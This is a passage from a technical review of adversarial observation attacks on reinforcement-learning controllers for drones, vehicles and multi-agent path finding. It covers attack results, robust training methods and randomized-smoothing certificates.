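Finally, the total cost of an episode can understate the harm when an attack ends the episode early. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked a single simulated drone that flies in circles and incurs a cost of 1 for each step beyond a boundary. Its mean cost per episode was 54.8 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but 43.2 at 0.10, because the flights had become shorter. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also report totals per episode, so their results could understate the harm too if attacked episodes ended early.

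A tester can partly correct for this by reporting, for each budget, the highest cost found at that budget or any smaller one. For the circling drone, this shows that the worst case at a budget of 0.10 is at least 54.8.

### One victim or several

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the number of compromised agents usually mattered more than the perturbation budget ε. The next table shows the increase in mean cost on the hand task as a multiple of the increase with one compromised agent, alongside two upper bounds from the game theory section.

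| | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| WCMASAC | 1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| MACPO | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Bound proportional to m | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Published bound (m²) | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of victims or more slowly, and much more slowly than the square of that number. This is weak evidence about the exact rate because the spreads are wide and there are only three values of m. The results also cannot be used to test the size of either bound, because the paper gives no Lipschitz constants for the trained policies.

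The comparison between m and ε is not quite even, because going from one victim to three triples m, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe the changes in ε as small. Saturation would also favour m. If an attacker already fully controls one drone, shifting that drone's observations further adds nothing, but a second victim gives the attacker another drone to misuse.

Harm can grow much faster when success depends on a threshold. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked StarCraft teams with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and played 32 games in each setting. A team of eight identical soldiers won 97 per cent of its games without an attack, 84 per cent with one victim and 29 per cent with two. The first victim lowered the win rate by 13 percentage points and the second by another 55, perhaps because the team could cover for one attacked member but not for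 two. A mixed team of the same size lost more of its games under attack, and its win rate fell from 90 per cent to 32 with one victim and to zero with two.

These attackers choose new victims at every step, so they need access to every agent's observations even though they falsify only one or two at a time. This makes them stronger than an attacker who has broken into two particular drones. On the six-agent running robot, at an L∞ budget of 0.05, Pham and colleagues reduced the reward by 80 per cent more when the attack learned which agents to target than when it picked them at random. Zhu and colleagues chose their victims at random, so they probably understate this harm.

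### An attacker with only recordings

Zhu and colleagues' guided attacks all use the victims' own networks, which a real attacker may not have. Fan and colleagues give their attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task. The attacker uses these to build models of the controller, the controller's surroundings and the states that safe behaviour avoids. It plans its false observations using only these models.

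The experiments use one agent and L∞ budgets. In the three tasks below, an episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step costs at most 1. The first task penalises crossing a boundary, and the other two penalise leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit.

| Task | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in circles | 1.1 | 80.6 | 96.8 | 124.8 |
| Car in a corridor | 0.1 | 1.9 | 58.5 | 256.6 |
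| Drone in a corridor | 0.0 | 8.7 | 65.6 | 256.1 |

The circling car already suffers most of its harm at the smallest budget. The car in the corridor barely reacts at 0.05, but at 0.20 its cost is about 85 per cent of the maximum. Testing only at 0.05 would therefore make it look by far the safer of the two. None of the three curves is proportional to ε, so the harm measured at one budget is a poor guide to the harm at another.

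The budgets apply to raw observations, so they also aren't comparable across tasks. In a driving simulator, ε = 0.007 was enough to raise the mean cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

Keeping a controller's recordings secret offers little protection. Fan and colleagues tested 11 pairs of independently trained controllers, attacking one controller in each pair with recordings of the other. The median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. The attacker needs examples of safe behaviour in the task, but they can come from another controller.

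Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot's software condenses the camera image and motion readings into 130 numbers, and the attacker could change each number by up to 0.1. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 runs with random noise within the same budget. This attack requires access to the robot's software, and the experiment did not test tampering with the scene in front of the camera.

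In another test at ε = 0.2, an attacker with access to the controller's gradients drove the robot off the track in all 9 runs. Random shifts matched to the attack in both L∞ and L2 size never did, so the direction of the shift mattered far more than its length.

### What an attack can refute

A successful attack disproves the claim that a policy is safe at that attack's budget. The MAPPO-Lag policy had a perfect record on the hand task, but under the strict form of safety it is not safe against every L∞ perturbation of up to 0.06. Under the average form, disproving a safety claim takes many episodes when the spread is wide. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it increases the cost at all, whether or not the cost crosses the threshold.

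An attack refutes a safety claim only if its perturbation falls within the claimed budget, measured in the same norm. The L∞ attack on the wheeled robot changes each of 130 dimensions by up to 0.1, so its L2 norm can be as large as 0.1 × √130, or about 1.14. It therefore refutes a claim of safety within an L2 ball of radius 1.14, but not within one of radius 0.1.

Simulation can also give the attacker more time than it would have in reality. With three victims, Zhu and colleagues' attacks took about 0.6 seconds to compute at each step, and a real drone would have kept flying during that time. Faster hardware would remove this delay, so the delay is a poor basis for a safety claim.

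A failed attack proves nothing about the worst case, because the attack may be weak or unsuited to the policy. For example, Zhu and colleagues' method needs gradients from both the policy and the critic, so it cannot be run unmodified on a controller that provides none, but this does not make the controller safer. In Zhou and Liu's tests, the team of eight soldiers won every game against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, even with two victims. Another attack with the same budget and number of victims reduced the win rate to 29 per cent.

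The danger is even clearer for the drone in the corridor. At ε = 0.10, the attack built from recordings raised its mean cost from 0 to 65.6, while uniform random noise, which requires no knowledge, raised it to 128.8. When Fan and colleagues gave their attack access to the controller's gradients, the cost reached 267.1. Testing with only the first attack would have revealed about a quarter of that cost.

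## Training experiments: what robustness to a budget costs in performance

When an attack reveals a weakness, the designer can retrain the policy to remove it. The new policy may then leave wider gaps or react more slowly to its neighbours, even on flights that nobody attacks, so making it more robust can reduce its clean performance.

### Two ways to train against a budget

In adversarial training, an attacker falsifies some or all observations, within the budget. The simulator still computes the reward from the true state, so a policy that relies too much on a false position loses reward, and training gradually changes its behaviour.

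The alternative, policy regularisation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. It usually has the form

κ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(· | o), π(· | o + δ) ),

where D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and the weight κ determines how much reward the policy should give up for steadier behaviour. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they separate. The total variation distance is then at most √(D/2), so a divergence of 0.005 keeps it below the 0.05 in the earlier examples. A small penalty therefore also means less harm in the game-theory bounds.

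The penalty ignores consequences, however. A switch from "hold" to "accelerate" costs as much on an empty route as it does beside another drone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced such a penalty for single agents in 2020, and Zhou and Liu extended it to teams in *RoMFAC* (2022). For each agent, Zhou and Liu search for the perturbation that makes its usual action least likely, and penalise the policy according to how unlikely that action becomes. They report that this made teams more robust in two simulations without lowering performance on accurate observations.

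### Training budgets that are too small or too large

Suppose a drone approaches a crossing where it must slow down if its neighbour is 20 metres away and should accelerate if the neighbour is 30 metres away. No other distances occur, but the attacker can change the reported distance by any amount within its budget.

With a training budget of 2 metres, the drone learns to slow down whenever it observes a distance of up to 22 metres, but it learns nothing about 23 metres. If an attacker with a budget of 3 metres reports 23 metres instead of 20, the drone may therefore accelerate into its neighbour.

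With a budget of 7 metres, adversarial training teaches the drone to slow down when it observes a neighbour within 27 metres. An attacker can now delay the drone by reporting 27 metres instead of 30, but without an attack the drone still observes 30 and accelerates. Performance without an attack drops only when the budget reaches 10 metres, because a neighbour observed at 30 metres may then really be 20 metres away, so the drone slows down.

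The penalty can reduce clean performance even at half that budget. It penalises the policy for changing its action within the ball around each observation. At 7 metres, the balls around 20 and 30 overlap, because the first extends up to 27 and the second down to 23. The policy can therefore avoid the penalty entirely only by taking the same action at 20 and 30 metres. If that action is to slow down, the drone is safe but slower on every flight. If κ is small, training may instead produce a policy that incurs some penalty and keeps its clean performance.

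Clean performance should therefore stay flat up to some radius and then fall. That radius depends on the distance between situations that need different actions. Testing this directly would require training the same team at several radii and measuring each policy with and without attacks. None of the experiments below did this. Their ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, mostly concern the penalties and their weights.

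### Drone traffic with corrupted positions

Zongo and colleagues trained policies for their drone traffic model on two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross once and later merge. Each aircraft observes up to five neighbours within 500 metres, and two aircraft less than 100 metres apart count as a near-collision.

The attacker can change each horizontal coordinate by up to 60 metres, the speed by up to 2 metres per second and the heading by up to 5 degrees. The position limit is based on measured satellite-navigation errors. The position limits for one aircraft form a square that contains an L2 ball of radius 60 metres and fits inside one of radius 85 metres. The attacker can falsify the positions of both aircraft in a pair, so two aircraft that are 100 metres apart may appear up to 270 metres apart.

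Searching for the worst perturbation at every training step would be slow, so Zongo and colleagues use a formula:

false state = s − κ · sign(∇V(s)).

Here κ is the list of limits, and the formula applies to each entry separately. V is a critic's estimate of expected future reward, so one gradient is enough. This is the L∞ attack from earlier with a different limit for each entry.

If the gradient changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, the formula's estimate of the lowest V in the box is wrong by at most ½L_V‖κ‖₂². The formula is exact if the gradient is constant throughout the box. The critic in the experiments is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps at some boundaries between the linear pieces, and no finite L_V exists there. Zongo and colleagues give another bound for that case.

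As noted earlier, V is the wrong quantity to minimise when only the observation is false, so even an observation that minimises V exactly may not be the most harmful one. The formula probably makes neighbours look too close, which may only cause unnecessary braking. An attacker that makes a close neighbour look far away could be more dangerous.

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy on accurate observations. They then froze it and trained a second policy while the attacker replaced each observation with a false one with probability R, which varied between 0 and 0.5. One penalty discouraged the second policy from acting differently on true and false observations, and another discouraged it from departing from the ordinary policy when observations were accurate.

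Across 100 simulated episodes at each setting, the ordinary policy kept near-collisions close to zero up to R ≈ 0.25, and the robust policy did so up to R ≈ 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy had about 5.

The experiment varied how often the attacker acts, but not how far it can shift an observation. At R = 0.35, an aircraft still receives accurate observations about two-thirds of the time and can correct a bad decision a second or two later, so the result does not show that an aircraft could withstand a constant attack with the same limits. Each corruption was also independent of the last, whereas a real spoofer can gradually pull a reported position away from the truth. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink against more persistent attacks.

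At R = 0, the robust policy was about as safe as the ordinary one. But the paper reports only near-collisions and minimum separation, not delays or travel times, so the robust policy may have stayed safe by flying more slowly.

The ablation shows that the two penalties depend on each other. Without the penalty that keeps the policy close to the ordinary one, near-collisions were frequent even at R = 0. This resembles the failure predicted for too large a budget, which can destroy useful behaviour by requiring the same action in too many situations, but every version had the same perturbation limits. Without the other penalty, the policy performed well at low R but deteriorated sharply above R ≈ 0.5.

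Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on the expected loss of reward:

loss ≤ γR/(1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B),

where Q_max is the largest possible size of the expected future reward and B is the average divergence between the action probabilities on true and false observations. The size of the perturbation matters only through B. With their discount factor of 0.99 and R = 0.35, the limit is useful only if B is below about 0.0017. Above that, it exceeds 2Q_max, the largest loss possible.

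Zongo and colleagues compared their policy only with the ordinary policy. As they acknowledge, this does not show that using their formula during training works better than using a slower search for perturbations or even random noise.

### Path finding without a visible loss

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), four agents must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. Each agent observes a 5-by-5 window as three layers of zeros and ones, which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal. All four use the same neural network. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 steps, so traffic jams lower it, but it does not count collisions.

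Ahmed combines both kinds of training. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.15 perturbs about 30 per cent of the training observations, and a penalty discourages the policy from changing its action under perturbations within the same budget. A second penalty, which takes less compute, uses random perturbations. Ahmed then keeps the version of the policy with the highest success rate under attack rather than the highest clean reward. A second recipe trains this policy further with a smoothness term, taken from work on L2 certificates, that encourages it to keep its preferred action under random noise.

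The table gives success rates in per cent. The 21 attack settings include gradient attacks and several kinds of sensor noise. In the last two columns, the attack takes ten small gradient steps from each of five random starting points, and the columns report the lowest of the five success rates.

| Policy | No attack | Mean of 21 settings | Worst of 21 settings | Repeated attack, ε = 0.20 | Repeated attack, ε = 0.30 |
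|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adversarial training and penalties | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| With smoothness term | 95.0 ± 0.8 | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 6.0 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

The improvement from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent depends heavily on one setting. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 per cent to a single gradient step at ε = 0.20, yet under the repeated attack at the same budget, the ordinary policy still succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time. If the attribution is right, the repeated attack, though more elaborate, did much less harm than one large step could. Under the repeated attack at ε = 0.30, the improvement is smaller, from 42.5 to 75.8 per cent.

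Ahmed trained the policies at a budget of 0.15, and their success rates fell when the attacker's budget exceeded that. This fits the prediction for a training budget that is too small. But the experiment cannot show whether training at 0.30 would have helped against stronger attacks, or how much it would have reduced performance.

The clean success rates barely differ. Each setting has 30 episodes with four agents, so the difference between 95.8 and 96.7 per cent is one agent in 120. A drop of a few percentage points in clean success could easily go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

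There is also reason to expect little loss of performance in this task, because an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.30 can never make two different scenes produce the same observation. Every entry in an accurate observation is 0 or 1, and the attacker can raise a 0 to at most 0.30 and lower a 1 to no less than 0.70. Rounding each entry would therefore undo the gradient attacks completely. Ahmed does not allow such preprocessing, because the aim is to improve the policy through training alone.

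An L2 budget with a radius of 1, or even 0.5, could cause a clean loss even though none was visible in L∞. Shifting all 75 entries by 0.30 gives an L2 length of about 2.6, but an L2 attacker with a radius of only 1 can concentrate its whole perturbation on a single entry and make an obstacle disappear. At an L2 radius of 0.5, two scenes can produce the same observation.

### Why attacking a moving copy made training collapse

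During training, Ahmed's attacker computes its perturbations from a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. In early experiments it used the current policy instead, and training collapsed within a few iterations. The policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, fell below 0.2 nats. The maximum for five actions is about 1.6 nats, and at 0.2 one action typically has a probability of about 96 per cent.

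An attack follows the gradient of the network it targets. If that network is still training, each update that blocks one perturbation leads the attacker to another, so the policy never faces a fixed set of perturbations. Ahmed argues that the only stable outcome is a deterministic policy, likely because a policy with almost all its probability on one action is hard to disturb with a small perturbation. But such a policy rarely tries other actions, and reinforcement learning needs those trials to find better behaviour.

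A moving target does not always cause a collapse. Ahmed's final method also searches for the worst perturbation of the current policy to compute its penalty, but the penalty starts only after the first 5 per cent of training and reaches its full weight gradually, which gives the policy time to learn the task.

The drawback of a frozen attacker is that the policy may learn to resist only the perturbations that work on the old copy. Ahmed checks for this by attacking each finished policy through its own gradients. Zongo and colleagues also train against a frozen critic but do not describe testing the robust policy against an attacker adapted to it.

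Too much smoothing caused a similar collapse. Ahmed gives the smoothness term a weight of 0.05 and reports that weights of 0.30 or more destroyed the policy's randomness within a few iterations. Clean success also fell, from 96.7 to 57.5 per cent, when Ahmed applied the smoothing after training, using situations recorded from the earlier robust policy. The smoothed policy reached situations that the recordings did not cover.

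### Perturbations linked over time

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study the persistent kind of attack that Zongo and colleagues leave out, but for a single agent. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ e_t, with e_t = e_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖,

where α is a positive constant below 1. The permitted change from one step to the next therefore grows with the perturbations that came before. The attack can start gently and become stronger without an abrupt jump, while each perturbation stays within an L∞ ball.

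Training computes bounds on the actions that the policy could take anywhere in the ball, without using an explicit attacker. A critic then learns the highest safety cost that these actions could cause, although the printed training loss takes the lowest cost, which is probably a slip. Two more constraints keep the rewards from following a pattern that an attacker could exploit.

The tests use a simulated ball and car. In the circle task, each follows a circular path near a dangerous area, and in the run task, each moves quickly between two boundaries. The table compares TCRL to the same learning method without robust training.

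| Task | Clean reward, ordinary | Clean reward, TCRL | Change | Clean safety cost, ordinary and TCRL | Cost under linked attack, ordinary and TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 807.7 | 669.3 | −17% | 7.8 and 0 | 75.4 and 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 1,132.5 | 1,031.6 | −9% | 4.6 and 0 | 241.5 and 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 174.8 | 160.5 | −8% | 0.2 and 0 | 2.7 and 2.4 |
| Car, run | 813.6 | 759.9 | −7% | 0 and 0 | 30.8 and 0.2 |

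TCRL lost clean reward in every task, but robustness does not explain all of the loss. In both ball tasks the ordinary policy committed violations even without an attack, so some of its extra reward came from unsafe behaviour. The fairest comparison is the car's run task, where TCRL lost about 7 per cent and neither policy had any clean safety cost. The 17 per cent loss is uncertain because the standard deviations in that task were around 200 points.

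The same experiments include a policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker of Liu and colleagues. Its clean reward was 6 to 31 per cent below the ordinary policy's, a larger loss than TCRL's in three of the four tasks. A policy trained with random noise lost less reward in most tasks, but the noise did not reliably protect it. In the ball's circle task, its safety cost under the linked attack was 72.8, almost as high as the ordinary policy's.

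TCRL had a higher safety cost under the maximum-cost attack than under the linked attack in all four tasks, for example 15.6 compared with 3.8 in the ball's circle task. The linked attack is therefore not the worst case, although the paper calls it "Worst-TC". TCRL also earned more reward under the linked attack than with no attack, 899.9 compared with 759.9 in the car's run. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to their policy's cautious strategy, but it also suggests that the attack is weak.

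The policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker had the lowest safety cost under that attack in every task. In both ball tasks, however, its cost under the linked attack was far higher than TCRL's (25.3 and 29.3). Good results after adversarial training may therefore hold mainly for the type of attack used in training.

### Connected vehicles: a controller behind the policy

In *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*, Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) combine a learned policy with a conventional controller. Their vehicles share information and drive among human-driven cars in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The policy chooses a lane and a throttle setting, and the controller then plans the movement with a robust barrier condition that must hold for every observation error within an L∞ bound.

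The Safe-RMM method trains the policy without perturbed observations. A second critic estimates the lowest future reward that an attacker could cause, and the policy learns to keep both this estimate and its ordinary reward high.

The tests add errors to each vehicle's observations of other vehicles' positions and speeds, but not to its observations of itself. The errors are either random values of up to 3 or steady values of mostly 4 to 5. The steady errors affect either all vehicles for part of an episode or some vehicles throughout. The table covers one condition without errors and three with them, each with 50 episodes. Efficiency combines speed and progress towards the goal.

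| Method | Junction: collisions | Junction: efficiency | Highway: collisions | Highway: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a barrier | 30–41 | 139–149 | 34–38 | 74–75 |
| Learned policy with an older barrier shield | 0–3 | 61–68 | 0–2 | 56–61 |
| New controller, ordinary training | 0 | 156–158 | 0 | 161–169 |
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 161–163 | 0 | 162–169 |

The controller accounts for nearly all of the safety. With it, even the policy from ordinary training had no collisions. Safe-RMM's extra critic improved efficiency by 3 to 4 per cent at the junction and made no consistent difference on the highway. The junction improvement also appeared without observation errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to better handling of the human-driven cars, whose positions and speeds varied between episodes.

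At the junction, the older barrier shield was less than half as efficient as the unprotected policy. The new controller was safer and more efficient than both the shield and the unprotected policy. A designer who uses a crude controller to measure how much robustness reduces performance may therefore overestimate the reduction. But the errors in these tests were random or steady, so the results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform against an attacker who optimises the errors to cause a collision.

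### Connected vehicles under attack

Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, use a deliberate attacker in CARLA. Three vehicles share information and use camera images to drive through a junction. The attacker alters the images with gradient steps that push the vehicles towards full throttle and wrong steering. It leaves five other inputs, such as the vehicle's speed, unchanged.

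The training combines an estimate of collision risk, a penalty for changing actions under attack, and separate constraints on safety and perturbation size. The table gives the average success rate (%) of the three vehicles over 50 episodes per setting.

| Scenario and method | No attack | All vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| T-junction, ordinary multi-agent training | 81 | 13 |
| T-junction, risk estimate only | 97 | 52 |
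| T-junction, full method | 98 | 84 |
| Four-way junction with traffic, earlier robust method (ERNIE) | 74 | 24 |
| Four-way junction with traffic, full method | 79 | 52 |

The full method did better than ordinary training even without an attack, but most of that gain came from the risk estimate. Adding the robust parts raised success without an attack by only one percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The result is still evidence that the robust parts don't greatly reduce success without an attack in this scenario. The full method lost much more of its success under attack in heavier traffic.

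Protecting one vehicle can help the others. When the attacker targeted only the second vehicle at the T-junction, the third vehicle's success rate fell from 78 to 40 per cent with ordinary training, but only from 100 to 90 per cent with the full method.

### A stated L2 radius that nobody varied

In these experiments, only Wang and colleagues set an explicit L2 limit on the attacker's perturbation, with a radius of 0.001. They chose this radius by hand from several candidates and report that such thresholds strongly affect the stability and performance of training, but they do not give results for the other candidates. Those results could have shown how an L2 budget affects clean performance.

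The attack in the tests is also much larger than the L2 radius of 0.001. Each of its 20 steps can change every pixel value by 0.1. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a 0.1 change to one value is 100 times this radius, and a step that changes all 38,400 values has an L2 length of about 20. The published formula does not project the image back into a smaller ball between steps. The success rates therefore do not measure robustness at this or any other L2 radius.

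The L∞ experiments give only indirect evidence of how much L2 robustness reduces performance. An L2 attacker has fewer options than an L∞ attacker with the same ε, so resisting it should not require a larger loss of clean performance. TCRL's loss of about 7 per cent in the car's run would therefore be a rough upper estimate for an L2 budget of the same radius in that task. The estimate does not extend to an L2 ball large enough to contain the whole L∞ ball, because an attacker could then shift one critical measurement by much more than ε.

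## Computed certificates: the radius within which a policy is proven stable

A certificate covers every perturbation within a stated radius, whereas the success rates in the training experiments cover only the attacks tested. Barrier functions can give such guarantees when the designer knows the equations of motion. For a trained neural network, the usual method is randomized smoothing, which only requires running the network many times and gives an L2 radius.

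### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed this form of smoothing for classifiers in 2019, and Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to teams. For a drone that chooses between a few actions, it works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the observation, which means an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ for each entry.
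2. Run the policy on the noisy observation and record the action.
3. Repeat this with fresh noise, for example 10,000 times.
4. Carry out the action that came up most often.

The result is a new policy, called the smoothed policy. Let p be the probability of the most frequent action under the noise. If p is above one half, no shift of the observation with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed policy's action. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.90 gives a radius of 0.128 and p = 0.99 gives 0.233.

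If the policy has more than two actions, the probability of the runner-up, p_B, can give a larger radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.1, p = 0.6 and four other actions at 0.1 each, the first formula gives 0.025 and the second 0.077.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the calculation uses a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the lower bound at 99 per cent confidence is about 0.9995, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.3σ.

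### Why Gaussian noise gives an L2 ball

When an attacker shifts the observation by δ, the noise surrounds the shifted observation instead of the true one. The attacker gains the most if the observations that lead to the top action all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shift points straight at that boundary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement with the same p loses more probability. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the true observation, so after the shift the top action has a probability of

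Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half until the shift reaches the boundary.

Only the Euclidean length of the shift matters, because Gaussian noise with the same σ in every entry is spread equally in all directions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives the total variation distance between the noise before and after the shift as 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 0.1, a shift of length 0.1 gives a distance of 0.38, whether it changes one entry or fifty. Other noise distributions can give certificates for other norms.

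This formula also helps with the game-theory bounds, which need a finite Lipschitz constant. Deterministic policies usually lack one, but a policy that acts on one noisy observation is random, and its action probabilities change by at most about 0.4‖δ‖₂/σ. If σ is 0.1 metres, its Lipschitz constant is at most 4 per metre.

### How much noise to add

Suppose a drone is heading straight for a doorway. It flies on if it observes the doorway's centre within 0.2 metres of its course, and brakes otherwise. For each σ, the table gives the radius in metres if p were known exactly, and the largest radius that 10,000 samples could certify at 99 per cent confidence.

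| σ | Probability of flying on | Radius with exact p | Limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 0.192 | 0.166 |
| 0.10 | 95.4% | 0.169 | 0.331 |
| 0.20 | 68.3% | 0.095 | 0.663 |
| 0.30 | 49.5% | none: the drone brakes | – |

At low noise, the number of samples limits the certificate, so adding noise increases the certified radius. Too much noise blurs the observation and makes the drone's choice of action less consistent, which shrinks the radius. At σ = 0.30, the smoothed drone brakes in front of a doorway it could fly through.

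### The original policy has no certificate

Chen and colleagues point out that smoothing certifies the smoothed policy rather than the original one. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the original policy accelerates in a tiny region next to the current observation, and the noise lands there 1 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed policy has a certified radius of 0.233, but an attacker can make the original policy accelerate with an almost invisible shift.

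Ahmed computed certificates for the path-finding policies at σ = 0.10, using 500 noise samples at each of 1,500 states.

| Policy | Mean certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training and penalties | 0.139 |
| With smoothness term during training | 0.141 ± 0.016 |
| With smoothness term applied afterwards (two versions) | 0.183 and 0.207 |

These radii do not apply to the policies evaluated in the previous section, which run without smoothing. When Ahmed ran the smoothed versions, clean success fell to about 65 per cent. Noise with σ = 0.10 on 75 entries has a typical length of 0.87, about six times the best-performing policy's certified radius at that noise level. Ahmed therefore uses the radii only to compare how smooth the policies are.

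A policy can have a large radius and still perform poorly. The two policies with the largest radii reached their goals less than 60 per cent of the time, even without smoothing or an attack. With 500 samples, the radius cannot exceed about 0.22. A policy that always waits would never deliver anything, yet it would have this maximum radius in every state.

The certificates also cover only a small part of the L∞ ball used in training. An L2 radius of 0.141 over 75 entries guarantees stability only for L∞ perturbations up to 0.016, about a ninth of the training budget of 0.15.

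### From one step to a whole episode

A certificate for one step proves that the attacker cannot change the action, but that action may itself be unsafe. For example, if a drone would fly into a wall without an attack, the certificate proves only that it would still do so under attack.

If every step of a safe flight has a certificate, the attacker cannot change any action, so the flight stays safe. But a single step without a certificate may lead the drone into states it would not otherwise have visited, where the earlier certificates no longer apply. Certificates can also be false. At 99 per cent confidence per step, a flight of 100 steps may contain one false certificate on average.

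Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of the whole episode instead, so individual actions may change. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent's action matters much more when the ball is near its paddle than when the ball is far away. Their attacker has one L2 budget B for all steps together,

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ B,

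and may spend it on the steps that matter most. The defence adds noise once to each new observation and acts on the result without taking a vote, so it needs almost no extra computing time in flight.

The attacker can choose each shift after observing how the agent reacted to earlier noise. The total disturbance over the episode then no longer follows a Gaussian distribution around a fixed centre, and the proof for a single step does not carry over. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way still cannot push the guarantee below what an attacker achieves in the worst possible environment by spending the whole budget on one entry of the first observation. If an outcome has probability p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

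Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

They apply the theorem to rewards, but it covers any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a flight avoids a collision. The next table assumes that σ = 0.1 and that 99 per cent of flights with the noise avoid collisions when nobody attacks. An attacker limited to ε per step can reach a total L2 norm of ε√T over T steps, which gives the second column.

| Budget for the episode, B | Limit per step over 100 steps | Guaranteed share of flights without a collision |
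|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 96.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 90.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 62.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 25.0% |

With a budget of 0.10, at most 9.2 per cent of flights end in a collision. If a collision has a safety cost of 1, this meets a threshold of 0.1 on the expected safety cost. No budget would satisfy the strict form of safety, because the theorem guarantees a 100 per cent probability of safety only if the policy already has one without an attack.

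Kumar and colleagues show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the environment. In their worst case, an episode's outcome depends entirely on one entry of the first observation, which is not true of most flights.

Kumar and colleagues certified average rewards in four simple tasks at 95 per cent confidence, using 10,000 episodes for each task. In a single round of Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an unprotected agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents also did far better under attack than guaranteed, though the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, so they may not scale to long flights either.

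### Certificates for teams

Mu and colleagues give each agent its own L2 ball. They smooth all the policies at once, compute a radius for each agent from how often it chose its top action, and take the smallest of these as the team's radius at that step.

Testing several agents at every step makes a false certificate more likely. Mu and colleagues control this with a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false certificates and weights each agent's test by the importance of its action for the team's reward. The team's radius then covers only the agents that pass the test. This is a serious gap for safety, because a drone that contributes little to the reward can still hit another one.

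A tree search certifies the reward of a whole episode. If an agent's most frequent action passes the test, the tree follows only that action. If it fails, the tree also follows the second most frequent action. The lowest total reward on any branch becomes the certified value. As printed, the algorithm requires the two leading actions to keep a combined probability above one half, which is not quite enough to guarantee that one of them wins the vote. If an attack left them with 26 and 25 per cent, a third action with 49 per cent would win. The certified rewards are therefore less secure than the radii for single actions.

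The table gives the certified radius and reward in two small games for teams trained with VDN and QMIX, two standard methods. Each certificate uses 10,000 noise samples.

| Game and method | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 2 agents, VDN | 0.012; 79.8 | 0.022; 79.8 | 0.031; 79.8 |
| Checkers, 2 agents, QMIX | 0.014; 20.0 | 0.037; 20.0 | 0.038; 20.0 |
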